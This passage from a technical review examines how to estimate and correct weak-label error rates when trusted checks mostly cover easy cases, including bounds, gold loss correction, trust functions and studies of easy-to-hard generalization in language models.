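| Reviewer | Easy cases checked | Hard cases checked | All cases checked | Errors found, as a share of all cases | Estimate from comparison with A | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
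| A | 40% | 0% | 20% | 2% | – | 2–82% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 14% | 30% | 14–54% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 7% | 17% | 7–57% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 40% | 4% | 10% | 4–64% |

The estimate divides the extra errors found by the extra cases checked. For B it is (14 − 2)/(60 − 20) = 30%, which is correct because B's checking rate is 40 percentage points higher than A's for both easy and hard cases, so the extra cases are a fair sample. C's extra checks are mostly easy cases. A more diligent reviewer helps only by checking hard cases, and D's extra checks are all easy, so comparing D with A gives 10%, as before.

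Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct exactly when the extra willingness to check is uncorrelated with the unrecorded chance of each label. They call this assumption too strong, and it seems especially doubtful for trusted labels, because a reviewer who is more willing to check will probably start with the easiest remaining cases. If the assumption fails, they use bounds instead. The last column gives the simplest bounds, which assume that a reviewer's unchecked cases are all right or all wrong. Because cases were assigned at random, every reviewer's range must contain the true rate (apart from sampling error), so the user can keep only the values common to all four ranges, which are 14% to 54%.

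Besides random assignment, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, require that the choice of decision-maker affects outcomes only through the decision itself. For gold labels, this means that A and B would give the same label to any case they both checked. If B guesses on hard cases, the method will count B's mistakes as information about the weak labeler. When there are many reviewers with few cases each, the estimates of leniency are also noisy, which can bias the result. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that avoids this bias by leaving each case out when measuring its own reviewer's leniency.

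### When experts all make the same choice

Comparing reviewers gives no information about cases that all of them treat alike. Some defendants in New Hampshire, including people arrested for murder, may not be eligible for bail, so even the most lenient judge's decisions can't show what those defendants would have done if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating the experts' agreement as a label. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the record. When the model estimates less than a 5% chance that an expert will make the choice that reveals the outcome, they take the experts' implied prediction as true. They then weight the remaining labeled cases in the usual way.

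The researchers tested this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers rejected few reports with high confidence. The method did much better with partly artificial labels, but the researchers had defined every rejected report as harmless, which made the workers' rejections correct by definition.

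A later version, from *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), works when only one expert has seen each case. It estimates whether a prediction of the experts' decision rests on many experts' past decisions or on only a few. This improved precision on cases that call workers considered risky but that rarely ended in a placement. The method assumes that consistent experts are correct, but they may share a mistake or a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't rule this out.

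The method is also a poor fit for cases that reviewers skip because they are hard. A judge who refuses bail is predicting how the defendant would behave, but an engineer who skips a complicated program isn't predicting that it is faulty. The method also works only if the skipped cases form a group that can be recognized from the record. In the 1,000-case example, the record shows no such group, because everyone appears to have the same 20% chance of being checked. The 2018 paper says its method neither solves nor worsens the problem of factors that experts can see but the data omit.

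### Worst-case bounds

A user who rejects all these assumptions can still calculate a range. The 800 unchecked labels might all be right or all be wrong, so the pool contains between 20 and 820 errors, or 2% to 82%. This range holds whatever reasons the reviewers had for checking the cases they did. The economist Charles Manski pioneered bounds of this kind in 1989.

The range is as wide as the unchecked share of the pool, here 80 percentage points. It can show that a weak labeler is too bad to use, but rarely that one is good enough. If reviewers kept finding errors in 10% of the cases they checked, they would have to check more than 94% of the pool to prove that the pool's error rate is below 15%.

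Modest assumptions can narrow the range a lot. If the unchecked cases have at least as many errors as the checked ones, the lower limit rises to 10%. If the labels are yes or no and the weak labeler does no worse than a coin toss on the unchecked cases, the upper limit falls to 42%. The coin-toss assumption is riskier because a weak model can be confidently wrong about a whole class of hard cases.

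More labels also narrow the range, even when they don't change the estimate. Verifying the other 300 checkable cases would leave the estimate at 10% but narrow the range to 5–55%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies the same idea to tail risk, the average loss in the worst outcomes, and ranks further labels by how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost.

### How different would the unchecked cases have to be?

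Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between an estimate that assumes no difference between checked and unchecked cases and a range that allows any difference. The user assumes how much worse the unchecked cases might be and calculates the resulting error rate. Among the checked cases, the odds of an error are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. If the odds are k times as high among the unchecked cases, their error rate is k/(9 + k).

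| Factor k | Error rate among unchecked cases | Error rate in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 4.85 | 35% | 30% |
| 10 | 53% | 44% |

A factor of about 4.85 reproduces the true error rate, but the user cannot know that this row is the right one. The table is more useful for testing a decision. If the user can tolerate an error rate of up to 20%, the weak labels become unacceptable once k passes 2.6, so the user has to judge whether unrecorded difficulty could plausibly have that much effect.

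Recorded features can suggest how large the effect of an unrecorded one might be. In the earlier pool of 10,000 cases, the weak labeler erred on 5% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, so difficulty multiplied the odds of an error by about 15.5. A limit of 2.6 would not be reassuring to anyone who had seen difficulty matter that much in a similar project. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach. It limits how far the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same record, and recommends reporting the resulting bounds. The limits have to come from knowledge of the field or from features of the setting, such as random assignment of cases to decision-makers.

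### Choosing between two rules without knowing their error rates

A user who only needs to know which of two labelers is better can sometimes find out even when both error rates are very uncertain. If the labels are yes or no, the two labelers are both right or both wrong wherever they agree, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose a new labeler makes 15 fewer errors than the old one on the 200 checked cases, and the two disagree on 10 of the 800 unchecked ones. Even if the old labeler is right on all 10, the new one makes 5 fewer errors overall.

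Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a much more general result of this type. They consider yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups, and judge a decision rule by its error rate in each group and by how unequally it treats the groups. Treatment is equal when both groups receive the favorable decision at the same rate, a measure that doesn't depend on the missing labels. They place no restriction on how the known outcomes were selected.

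Their test fills in every missing label with the current rule's decision, so the current rule makes no errors on those cases. This makes the current rule as hard to beat as possible. If another rule with no greater inequality still has a lower error rate in both groups, it will also be more accurate for both under every other way of filling in the labels. Liu and colleagues show how to construct such a rule whenever one exists, and how to calculate the improvement it guarantees.

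The result doesn't give either rule's error rate. It also requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every recorded type of case, so it doesn't cover types that nobody has checked. In the two-labeler example, the guarantee would no longer hold if the labelers disagreed on 15 or more of the unchecked cases. Since labelers tend to disagree on hard cases and reviewers tend to skip them, many real comparisons will probably remain undecided.

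### Would recording difficulty help?

Reviewers could rate how difficult each case looks before they decide whether to check it. If they do this for every case, including those they skip, the user can add the rating to x. The labels are then missing at random (MAR), provided that no other unrecorded factor affects both the decision to check and the weak labeler's errors.

The difficulty rating doesn't have to be accurate, but it has to be the one reviewers used to choose which cases to check. Suppose the hard half of the 1,000 cases can be checked, though slowly, and reviewers misjudge the difficulty of one case in five. The 500 cases they rate easy contain 400 easy and 100 hard ones, with an error rate of 18%. The 500 they rate hard have an error rate of 42%. If the reviewers check 150 random cases from those rated easy and 50 from those rated hard, the unweighted estimate of the overall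 error rate is 24%. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 cases gives the correct 30%.

If the reviewers make the same ratings but give up whenever a case turns out to be hard, every completed check comes from the easy half, whatever its rating, and the weighted estimate is again 10%. The user could at least detect the problem from a log of abandoned checks. If the reviewers can't check the hard half, good ratings will identify the 500 cases without trusted labels but can't supply those labels. The user would then replace the false estimate of 10% with bounds of 5–55%.

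Overconfidence causes a different problem, because reviewers who overrate their ability may complete a check and record the wrong gold label. A small study by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, suggests this could happen. Students and staff at a German university campus worked on four mathematics problems, in three rounds of 21, 36 and 23 people, and could use ChatGPT. In the last round, 80% said they could prove that their solution to the hardest problem was correct, but only 11 of 23 answers (48%) were. On an easier problem about triangles, 81% said they could prove their solution, and 81% of answers were correct.

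The evidence is thin because Hümmer and colleagues used a convenience sample without a control group and never tested whether people could verify a solution. They asked only people who had used ChatGPT about their confidence, so the 80% and the 48% may describe different groups. One summary table gives the accuracy on the hardest problem as 13%, which contradicts the count of 11 out of 23. Still, 61% of participants rated that problem "complex", compared with 4% for the triangle problem. A project that wants to record difficulty may learn more by asking reviewers how hard a case looks than by asking whether they could verify it.

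## Do label corrections learned on easy cases work on hard ones?

People often correct weak labels before training a model on them. If reviewers can check only easy cases, the correction has to be learned from those and then used to repair or filter labels on hard cases. An error rate measured on easy cases won't apply to hard ones, but the signs that a particular label is wrong might, so a correction based on those signs is more likely to work.

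### Gold loss correction

The 2018 method from Hendrycks and colleagues, called *gold loss correction*, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the pool to predict the weak label from the input.
2. Run it on the trusted cases and average its predictions separately for each true label. Each average becomes one row of the transition matrix.
3. Train a second model to predict the true label. On pool cases, pass its prediction through the matrix before comparing it with the weak label. On trusted cases, compare it with the gold label directly.

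Suppose the matrix shows that the weak labeler flips 5% of true "yes" labels and 5% of true "no" labels. If the model gives a case a probability g of being truly "yes", the matrix converts g to 0.95g + 0.05(1 − g), the probability that the weak label is "yes". Training adjusts g until the weak-label probability matches how often similar inputs have a weak "yes".

In the running example, a trusted set with only easy cases produces this matrix. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the method treats every weak label as 95% reliable, although the labels on hard cases are only 55% reliable. In a group of hard cases that look alike and are all truly "yes", 55% have a weak "yes", so training settles on g = (0.55 − 0.05)/0.90 ≈ 56%. With the correct error rate of 45%, g would be (0.55 − 0.45)/0.10 = 100%.

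The model still favors the correct answer here because the weak labeler flips both labels equally often. Suppose the labeler instead misses 60% of true "yes" answers among hard cases and wrongly marks 30% of true "no" answers as "yes". It still errs on 45% of hard cases, but only 40% of the group now has a weak "yes", so g falls to (0.40 − 0.05)/0.90 ≈ 39%. The model then learns to answer "no" for cases whose true answer is always "yes", however large the pool is.

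A representative trusted set wouldn't fully solve this problem either. It would give a flip rate of 17%, and the method would still treat the labels on hard cases as 83% reliable. Separate matrices for easy and hard cases would work, but estimating the one for hard cases requires hard cases with trusted labels.

When the trusted and weakly labeled data match, gold loss correction can cope with errors that depend on the input. Hendrycks and colleagues labeled small photographs with a partly trained network that was right 40% of the time. With 1% of the training images trusted, gold loss correction lowered the test error rate from 28.3% without correction to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, it lowered the rate from 25.9% to 19.2%. But the trusted images were a random sample, so they included hard ones.

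### Relabeling with a second model

A relabeling model uses the trusted cases to learn when to replace a weak label. In the running example, the trusted cases are all easy, and 475 of their weak labels are correct and 25 are wrong. The model could get 95% of these cases right by never changing a label. If it did the same on the 3,000 hard cases, it would leave 1,350 errors where the user expected 150.

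The model might instead learn to replace the weak label whenever its own prediction differs. That could help on hard cases, but the trusted set can't show how accurate its predictions are there. If the model relabeled every hard case and was right half the time, errors would rise from 1,350 to 1,500.

Relabeling also needs more trusted data than estimating a matrix. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their method, gold loss correction, with *distillation*, which trains a network on trusted cases and mixes its predictions with the weak labels. With 1% of the photographs trusted, distillation had an error rate of 60.4%, more than twice that of training on uncorrected weak labels. With 10% trusted, its error rate was 17.8%, slightly lower than that of gold loss correction.

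### Trust functions

A newer approach uses the weak labeler's internal computations to estimate whether a label is correct. In *Trust Functions*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, a small neural network estimates the chance that the weak teacher's answer is correct. Its input is the teacher's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes, taken at the last word or symbol of the answer. The researchers train this network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's answers to other questions. They train the student on the highest-scoring answers.

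In the mathematics experiments, the researchers trained the network on MATH, a set of competition problems, and applied it to OMNI-MATH, a set of harder, Olympiad-level problems. Students learned from the selected answers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a student when its answer matches the label. They then tested the students on AIME, a difficult high-school competition. All the teachers and students were Qwen3 models.

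The scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The AUC, here the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, was 0.81 to 0.83. With the smallest teacher, 69% of the selected labels were correct, a figure the paper calls *purity*. Students trained on these labels did almost as well as students trained on the same number of true labels:

| Teacher → student | Untrained student | Random selection | Trust filter | True labels | Recovery, random | Recovery, filter |
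|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B → 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| 1.7B → 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| 4B → 8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| 8B → 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% | 83.2% | 89.2% |

The model names give the number of parameters in billions. *Recovery* is the share of the improvement from training on true labels that training on weak labels also achieves. It measures improvement from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's, which PGR uses. Recovery is stricter here because the untrained 4B student already beat its teacher, which scored 4.3%. Random selection would have had a PGR of 82% in that run.

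### How much does the filter add?

Random selection already recovered 72% to 85% of the improvement, and the filter added 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The significance tests compare the filter with true labels, not with random selection, so they don't show whether the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The comparison may understate the filter's value, though. In mathematics, the researchers used the true answers to find the difficulty levels where the model was more accurate, and the "random" selection drew more heavily on those levels. They also used true answers to decide how many labels to keep. A user without true answers for the target problems couldn't do either, and a plain random sample might have done worse.

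Random selection might also do well because the students are Qwen models. Earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with *spurious* rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. A Qwen student's improvement is therefore weak evidence that its labels were good.

To check this, the researchers trained a student from the Llama family, which is much less prone to the effect, with Gemma3-1B as the teacher. They trained the trust function on grade-school problems from GSM8K, then used it to select 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems. The untrained student scored 45.8% on a MATH test. Training on randomly selected weak labels lowered this to 43.0%, and training on the labels in which the teacher was most confident lowered it to 41.3%. Training on the labels selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% the student reached with true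 labels. The paper reports that this recovered 92.2% of the gain from true labels, but these accuracies imply about 90%.

This control is good evidence that the filter can matter a lot. But about 95% of the labels the filter selected in the control were correct, compared with 69% on OMNI-MATH. None of the runs trained a student outside the Qwen family on filtered labels as noisy as those from OMNI-MATH, so spurious rewards could still explain part of the main result.

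### Does the filter work on hard cases?

A high AUC doesn't prove that a filter can recognize wrong labels on hard cases. In the running example, a filter that could only tell easy cases from hard ones would reach an AUC of about 0.80, because most of the wrong labels are on hard cases. But it couldn't tell which hard cases were labeled correctly.

The OMNI-MATH selections suggest that difficulty plays a large part. With the 1.7B teacher, the filter selected these answers:

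| Difficulty level | Problems | Selected | Selected labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 192 (80%) |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 71 (67%) |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 7 (19%) |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 3 (21%) |

Two-thirds of the problems (1,847) are at level 4 or above. The filter kept only 51 of these, and 41 of the 51 labels were wrong. With the larger teachers, about 44% of the selected labels at these levels were correct. The filter may still have improved on the teachers' unfiltered answers, but a high score was not a reliable sign that the label for a hard problem was correct. The students' gains on AIME came mainly from training on easier problems, much as if they had trained only on easy trusted cases.

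The researchers studied the same preference in chess, where puzzles have difficulty ratings. The filter again favored easier puzzles. As a control, they drew random puzzles with the same mix of ratings but without selecting for correct labels:

| Student | Random selection | Random, same difficulty as the filter's | Trust filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
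| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's gain with the smallest student and about a third with the next one. They didn't help the two largest students at all, so the filter must have been doing something else. In a separate chess test, a trust function had an AUC of 0.74 when it used the teacher's hidden state from before the answer and 0.96 when it used the state from after. The first score reflects what can be learned from the teacher's reading of the puzzle, including its difficulty, so the rest must come from the answer. But the trust function was trained on the same kind of chess puzzles it scored, so these results don't show what it detects when the target problems are harder.

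Some of the filtered chess students beat students trained on true labels, and the choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels. The largest student scored 44.1% when trained on the teacher's moves for the selected puzzles, and 43.6% when the researchers replaced those moves with the official best moves. It scored 39.9% when trained on true labels for other puzzles. Recovery therefore reflects both the quality of the labels and the usefulness of the selected examples.

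### Transfer between question sets and formats

On multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and applied it to five other question sets. With the smallest Qwen teacher, the average AUC was 0.92 and about 98% of the selected labels were correct. In one case, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo student with a smaller OLMo teacher recovered 12% of the improvement when trained on randomly selected labels and 96% when trained on filtered ones. Across eight students, training on filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels in five runs, better in one and worse in two.

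The AUC was almost perfect on three of the sets (two versions of ARC, and OpenBookQA), but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. *Trust Functions* attributes the strong average to the size of MMLU, which has about 100,000 training examples. But the training split usually distributed with MMLU collects questions from older sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that split, the trust function was probably trained on many of the questions it scored, and the SciQ and SocialIQA results are better evidence of how well it transfers. Neither result tests transfer from easy to hard questions, because MMLU includes professional exams.

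Transfer failed when the format of the task changed. A trust function trained on chess did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56. The signs of a correct answer in a model's hidden states are therefore partly specific to the task. A company that can check short programs shouldn't assume that a filter trained on them will also work on research reports, for example.

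A larger trusted set also helps. In chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 training examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, even though the puzzles came from the same source. A project with 500 gold labels should expect results near the lower end, and mismatch could reduce them further.

### A threshold needs labels from the target

A user of a trust function must decide how high a score is high enough. The researchers propose taking a small labeled sample from the target distribution and calculating, for each possible threshold, an upper limit on the share of wrong labels among the cases that pass:

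upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of sampled cases above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The user picks the lowest threshold whose limit is acceptable. With 3,000 labeled chess puzzles, δ = 0.1 and a maximum error rate of 10%, this kept 16.1% of the pool, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%.

The formula holds for a threshold chosen in advance, but the researchers chose theirs after trying many. Allowing for all 3,000 possible thresholds raised the lowest achievable limit to 15.1%, so no threshold met the 10% target with a full guarantee. They suggest trying fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the sample and calculating the limit on another.

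The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the labeled sample. If the user in the running example applied the formula to the 500 easy trusted cases, 25 of which have wrong weak labels, the upper limit would be 5% + 4.8% = 9.8% with no filtering. The user would accept the whole pool, although 17% of its labels are wrong.

### Asking whether the student already knows

A system can try to predict when the strong student doesn't need the weak teacher's labels, instead of judging the labels themselves. Lang, Huang and Li (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". To get the training data, they have the model answer an existing set of questions with known answers and mark whether each response is right.

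On new questions, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With a 14-billion-parameter student and a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, this raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on BoolQ (a reading test), and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA (a test of commonsense reading). With true labels, the student's accuracy was about 90% to 93%.

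The method depends on P(IK) staying accurate on unfamiliar questions. Lang and colleagues trained it on ARC's science questions and measured its AUC on other sets:

| Target questions | P(IK) trained on the target set | P(IK) trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
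| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

They conclude that P(IK) generalizes across tasks and levels of difficulty. Transfer to SciQ supports this, but the table shows that the ARC-trained classifier did slightly worse than chance on mathematics, which they list among the tasks to which P(IK) generalizes. The subject changes along with the difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of harder questions.

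Overconfidence on hard questions would be particularly harmful here, because the student would replace weak labels with its own mistakes and then train on them. In the running example, 55% of the weak labels on hard cases are correct, so replacing them helps only if the student's answers are correct more often than that, which can't be confirmed using the trusted easy cases.

### When the weak labeler learned from different data

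The weak labeler may itself have been trained on a different distribution. In the ImageNet experiment by Jeon and colleagues, this left the student less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of degraded image. Their method, RAVEN, is designed to prevent this without gold labels from the new distribution.

RAVEN uses several weak models, which normally differ only in their random starting values. These models perform similarly on familiar data, but their performance can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. The strong model trains on a weighted average of their predictions. Training alternates between adjusting the strong model to fit the average and adjusting the weights so that the average fits the strong model. Suppose three weak models give a case a 90%, 80% and 20% chance of being "yes", and the strong model gives it 85%. The method then shifts weight away from the third model. A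 weak model that often disagrees with the strong model gradually loses influence.

At the start of training, the strong model's predictions are poor, and this process could give more weight to whichever weak model shares its mistakes. RAVEN therefore starts with equal weights and trains only on the cases where all the weak models agree. In most runs, the most accurate weak model ended up with the highest weight, although the method never used the true labels.

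The tests covered wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods. Average accuracy was 46.8% for a student with a single teacher, 49.7% with three equally weighted teachers and 52.0% with RAVEN. The same student averaged about 84% when trained on true labels, so RAVEN left most of the gap unclosed. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over the equally weighted teachers, which is the relative increase in average performance gap recovered (PGR), from about 10% to 16%.

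RAVEN came much closer to the ceiling on Amazon reviews by new reviewers. A Llama student's accuracy improved from 68.6% to 71.1%, compared with 72.2% when trained on true labels. On medical exam questions from a different country, a 7-billion-parameter student's PGR rose from 18% to 43%, but its accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 26.5%. The teacher and the ceiling were less than two points apart, so a small change in accuracy produced a large change in PGR.

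Adaptive weights help when at least one weak model is right. If all of them mislabel a type of hard case in the same way, RAVEN will treat those cases as easy and train on the wrong labels first. It also gives each weak model a single weight for the whole dataset, so it can't favor one model on easy cases and another on hard ones. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each case, but these worked worse, apparently because they were harder to optimize. They also acknowledge that random starting values may not reproduce the differences between human experts, who may make the same mistakes because they had the same training.

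### When the weak labels change their meaning

A correction can also stop working because the source of the weak labels changes, which is one reason to audit an AI judge again after an update. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, from April 2026, calls this *supervision drift* and defines it as a change between settings in P(ỹ | x), the distribution of weak labels given the input. This can happen because the weak labeler makes different errors or because the correct labels for the same inputs have changed.

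The study uses data from human cells with Cas13d, a tool that cuts RNA and leaves DNA unchanged. Nobody directly measured how well the tool worked on each RNA molecule, so the researchers used the change in the molecule's level between day 2 and day 7 as a weak label. They trained models to predict this label from the levels at one time and tested them in other settings. Using day-2 levels, a linear model explained 36% of the variation in the labels, and 33% when it had trained on a different type of cell. When tested on day-7 levels, the model trained on day 2 did worse than predicting the average label for every molecule. More flexible models also failed when moved from day 2 to day 7.

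The researchers interpret this as evidence of supervision drift, but the design makes that hard to establish. The weak labels were the same in every setting, and only the input measurements changed. The label also subtracts the day-2 level from the day-7 level, so any random error in the day-2 measurements correlates them with the label. This correlation may explain part of the success on day 2.

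A stricter check used labels built from separate molecules. The linear model explained only 5% of the variation on day 2, and it also failed when trained on the other cell type. The contrast between successful transfer across cells and failed transfer across time therefore disappeared, although *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* describes the overall pattern as unchanged. The laboratory also used a different RNA sequencing method on day 7, which could have changed the measurements without any change in the cells. Separating these explanations would require direct measurements of the tool's effect at both times, and the dataset has none.

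## Can a model trained only on easy trusted cases handle hard ones?

A user whose experts can check only easy cases might be able to discard the weak labels rather than repair them, and the mismatch would then need no correction. A strong model learns a great deal from ordinary text before it sees any labeled examples, so a few hundred easy questions with correct answers may be enough for it to answer hard ones correctly too. In the running example, a model trained on the 500 easy trusted cases would have to get more than 55% of the hard ones right to improve on the weak labels.

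### Early results

Burns and colleagues (2023) tested models on chess puzzles, where the task is to find the best first move. They trained the models on easy puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models did no better than they did *zero-shot*, meaning without any puzzle training.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got much better results with exam and trivia questions. They measured the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

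SGR = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with no examples)

All three accuracies are measured on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, SGR is 80%. Unlike performance gap recovered (PGR), SGR uses no weak labels and takes the untrained strong model as its baseline.

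The main tests used Llama-2-70B, a *base model*, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, fitted a simple classifier to its hidden states, or fine-tuned it on 160 examples. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics. The researchers separated easy questions from hard ones using six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Easy arithmetic problems took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven.

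With solved examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six measures. On two of the four question sets, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Fine-tuning gave similar results on three sets but did worse on the arithmetic problems. SGR fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

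Easy examples can even work better than hard ones if the labels on hard examples are wrong more often. On the college questions, training on easy examples with 10% wrong labels beat training on hard examples with 20% wrong labels. This matters for trusted sets because experts who force themselves to label hard cases will get more of them wrong than easy ones.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has and teach it little new. To check whether the model was only learning the answer format, they gave it trivially simple examples in the same format. Its accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were, so learning the format can't be the whole explanation.

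If they are right, easy labels will help only with hard questions that the model could already answer in some sense. College science is a favorable case because textbooks and websites cover it thoroughly. The model may also have seen the test questions during its original training, which the researchers couldn't rule out. A hard chess puzzle may be less favorable because the model has to work out a new position. A high SGR, like a high PGR, may mean little if the gap is small.

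### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied *generators*, which write solutions, separately from *evaluators*, which score them. Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so they expected evaluators trained on easy problems to handle hard ones better than generators would. They trained on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and tested on 500 problems from all five.

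The generators scored only slightly lower when trained without hard problems. The best 34-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 35.4% when trained on all levels and 32.2% when trained only on the easy ones. But nearly half of the test problems were easy, so the loss on the hard ones could be larger than the difference in overall scores.

To test the evaluators, the researchers had a generator write many solutions to each problem. They compared a majority vote over the final answers with a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. With the same number of solutions, the weighted vote was more accurate, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5. This is good evidence that the evaluator could recognize correct solutions to problems harder than any it had trained on.

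A test on programming problems gave a similar result. The researchers trained a 34-billion-parameter generator and evaluator on introductory problems and tested them on interview problems. A single sampled program passed every test for 3.3% of these problems. When the evaluator chose among 16 programs, the chosen program passed every test for 10.7%. Choosing at random would have given about 3.3%.

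Sun and colleagues then used evaluators as the source of reward in reinforcement learning. Here the gains were mostly on easy problems:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on easy PRM800K solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| The same, then rewarded by the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuned on easy MetaMath solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
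| The same, then rewarded by the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned on MetaMath solutions of all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

PRM800K and MetaMath are two collections of worked solutions. The paper emphasizes the 34.0% score, which beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all difficulty levels. But the percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% with MetaMath means only three more hard problems solved, and the rise with PRM800K means seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the evaluators can choose among existing solutions to hard problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can teach a model to write better ones.

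The trust functions trained on easier mathematics problems are also evaluators, and they approved very few answers to the hardest problems. An evaluator may do better at ranking several answers to one problem than at deciding which problems have a correct answer.

### Ten levels of difficulty

School grades and competition levels reflect people's idea of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead ranked questions by how language models had answered them. They collected published results for thousands of models on six benchmarks and analyzed them with *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to compare questions and students. The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, gives each question i a difficulty βᵢ and each student j an ability θⱼ:

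P(student j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here the students are language models. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. The estimated abilities and difficulties are the values that best explain all the recorded answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by the share of models that got them wrong.

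When Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty using only a quarter of the models, the order hardly changed. Newer models that hadn't contributed to the ranking also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The results were much less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to their training group. They improved less on groups that were much easier or harder, and some did worse there than they had zero-shot.

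On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on slightly harder groups but much worse on the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy was also poor. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made the model worse at easy questions. Arithmetic was a partial exception, with moderate transfer between difficulty levels for the Qwen models but almost none for the Llama models.

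Some of these results provide little evidence about transfer. Training on ARC's science questions barely changed accuracy at any level, but each group had only 117 questions, and these models could probably answer most of them already. The researchers also didn't report a model's accuracy on its own training group, since it had seen those questions. The results therefore lack the ceiling needed to calculate SGR, the accuracy on hard questions after training on equally hard ones. Results from neighboring groups are the nearest substitute.

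### Questions that are hard for people or for models

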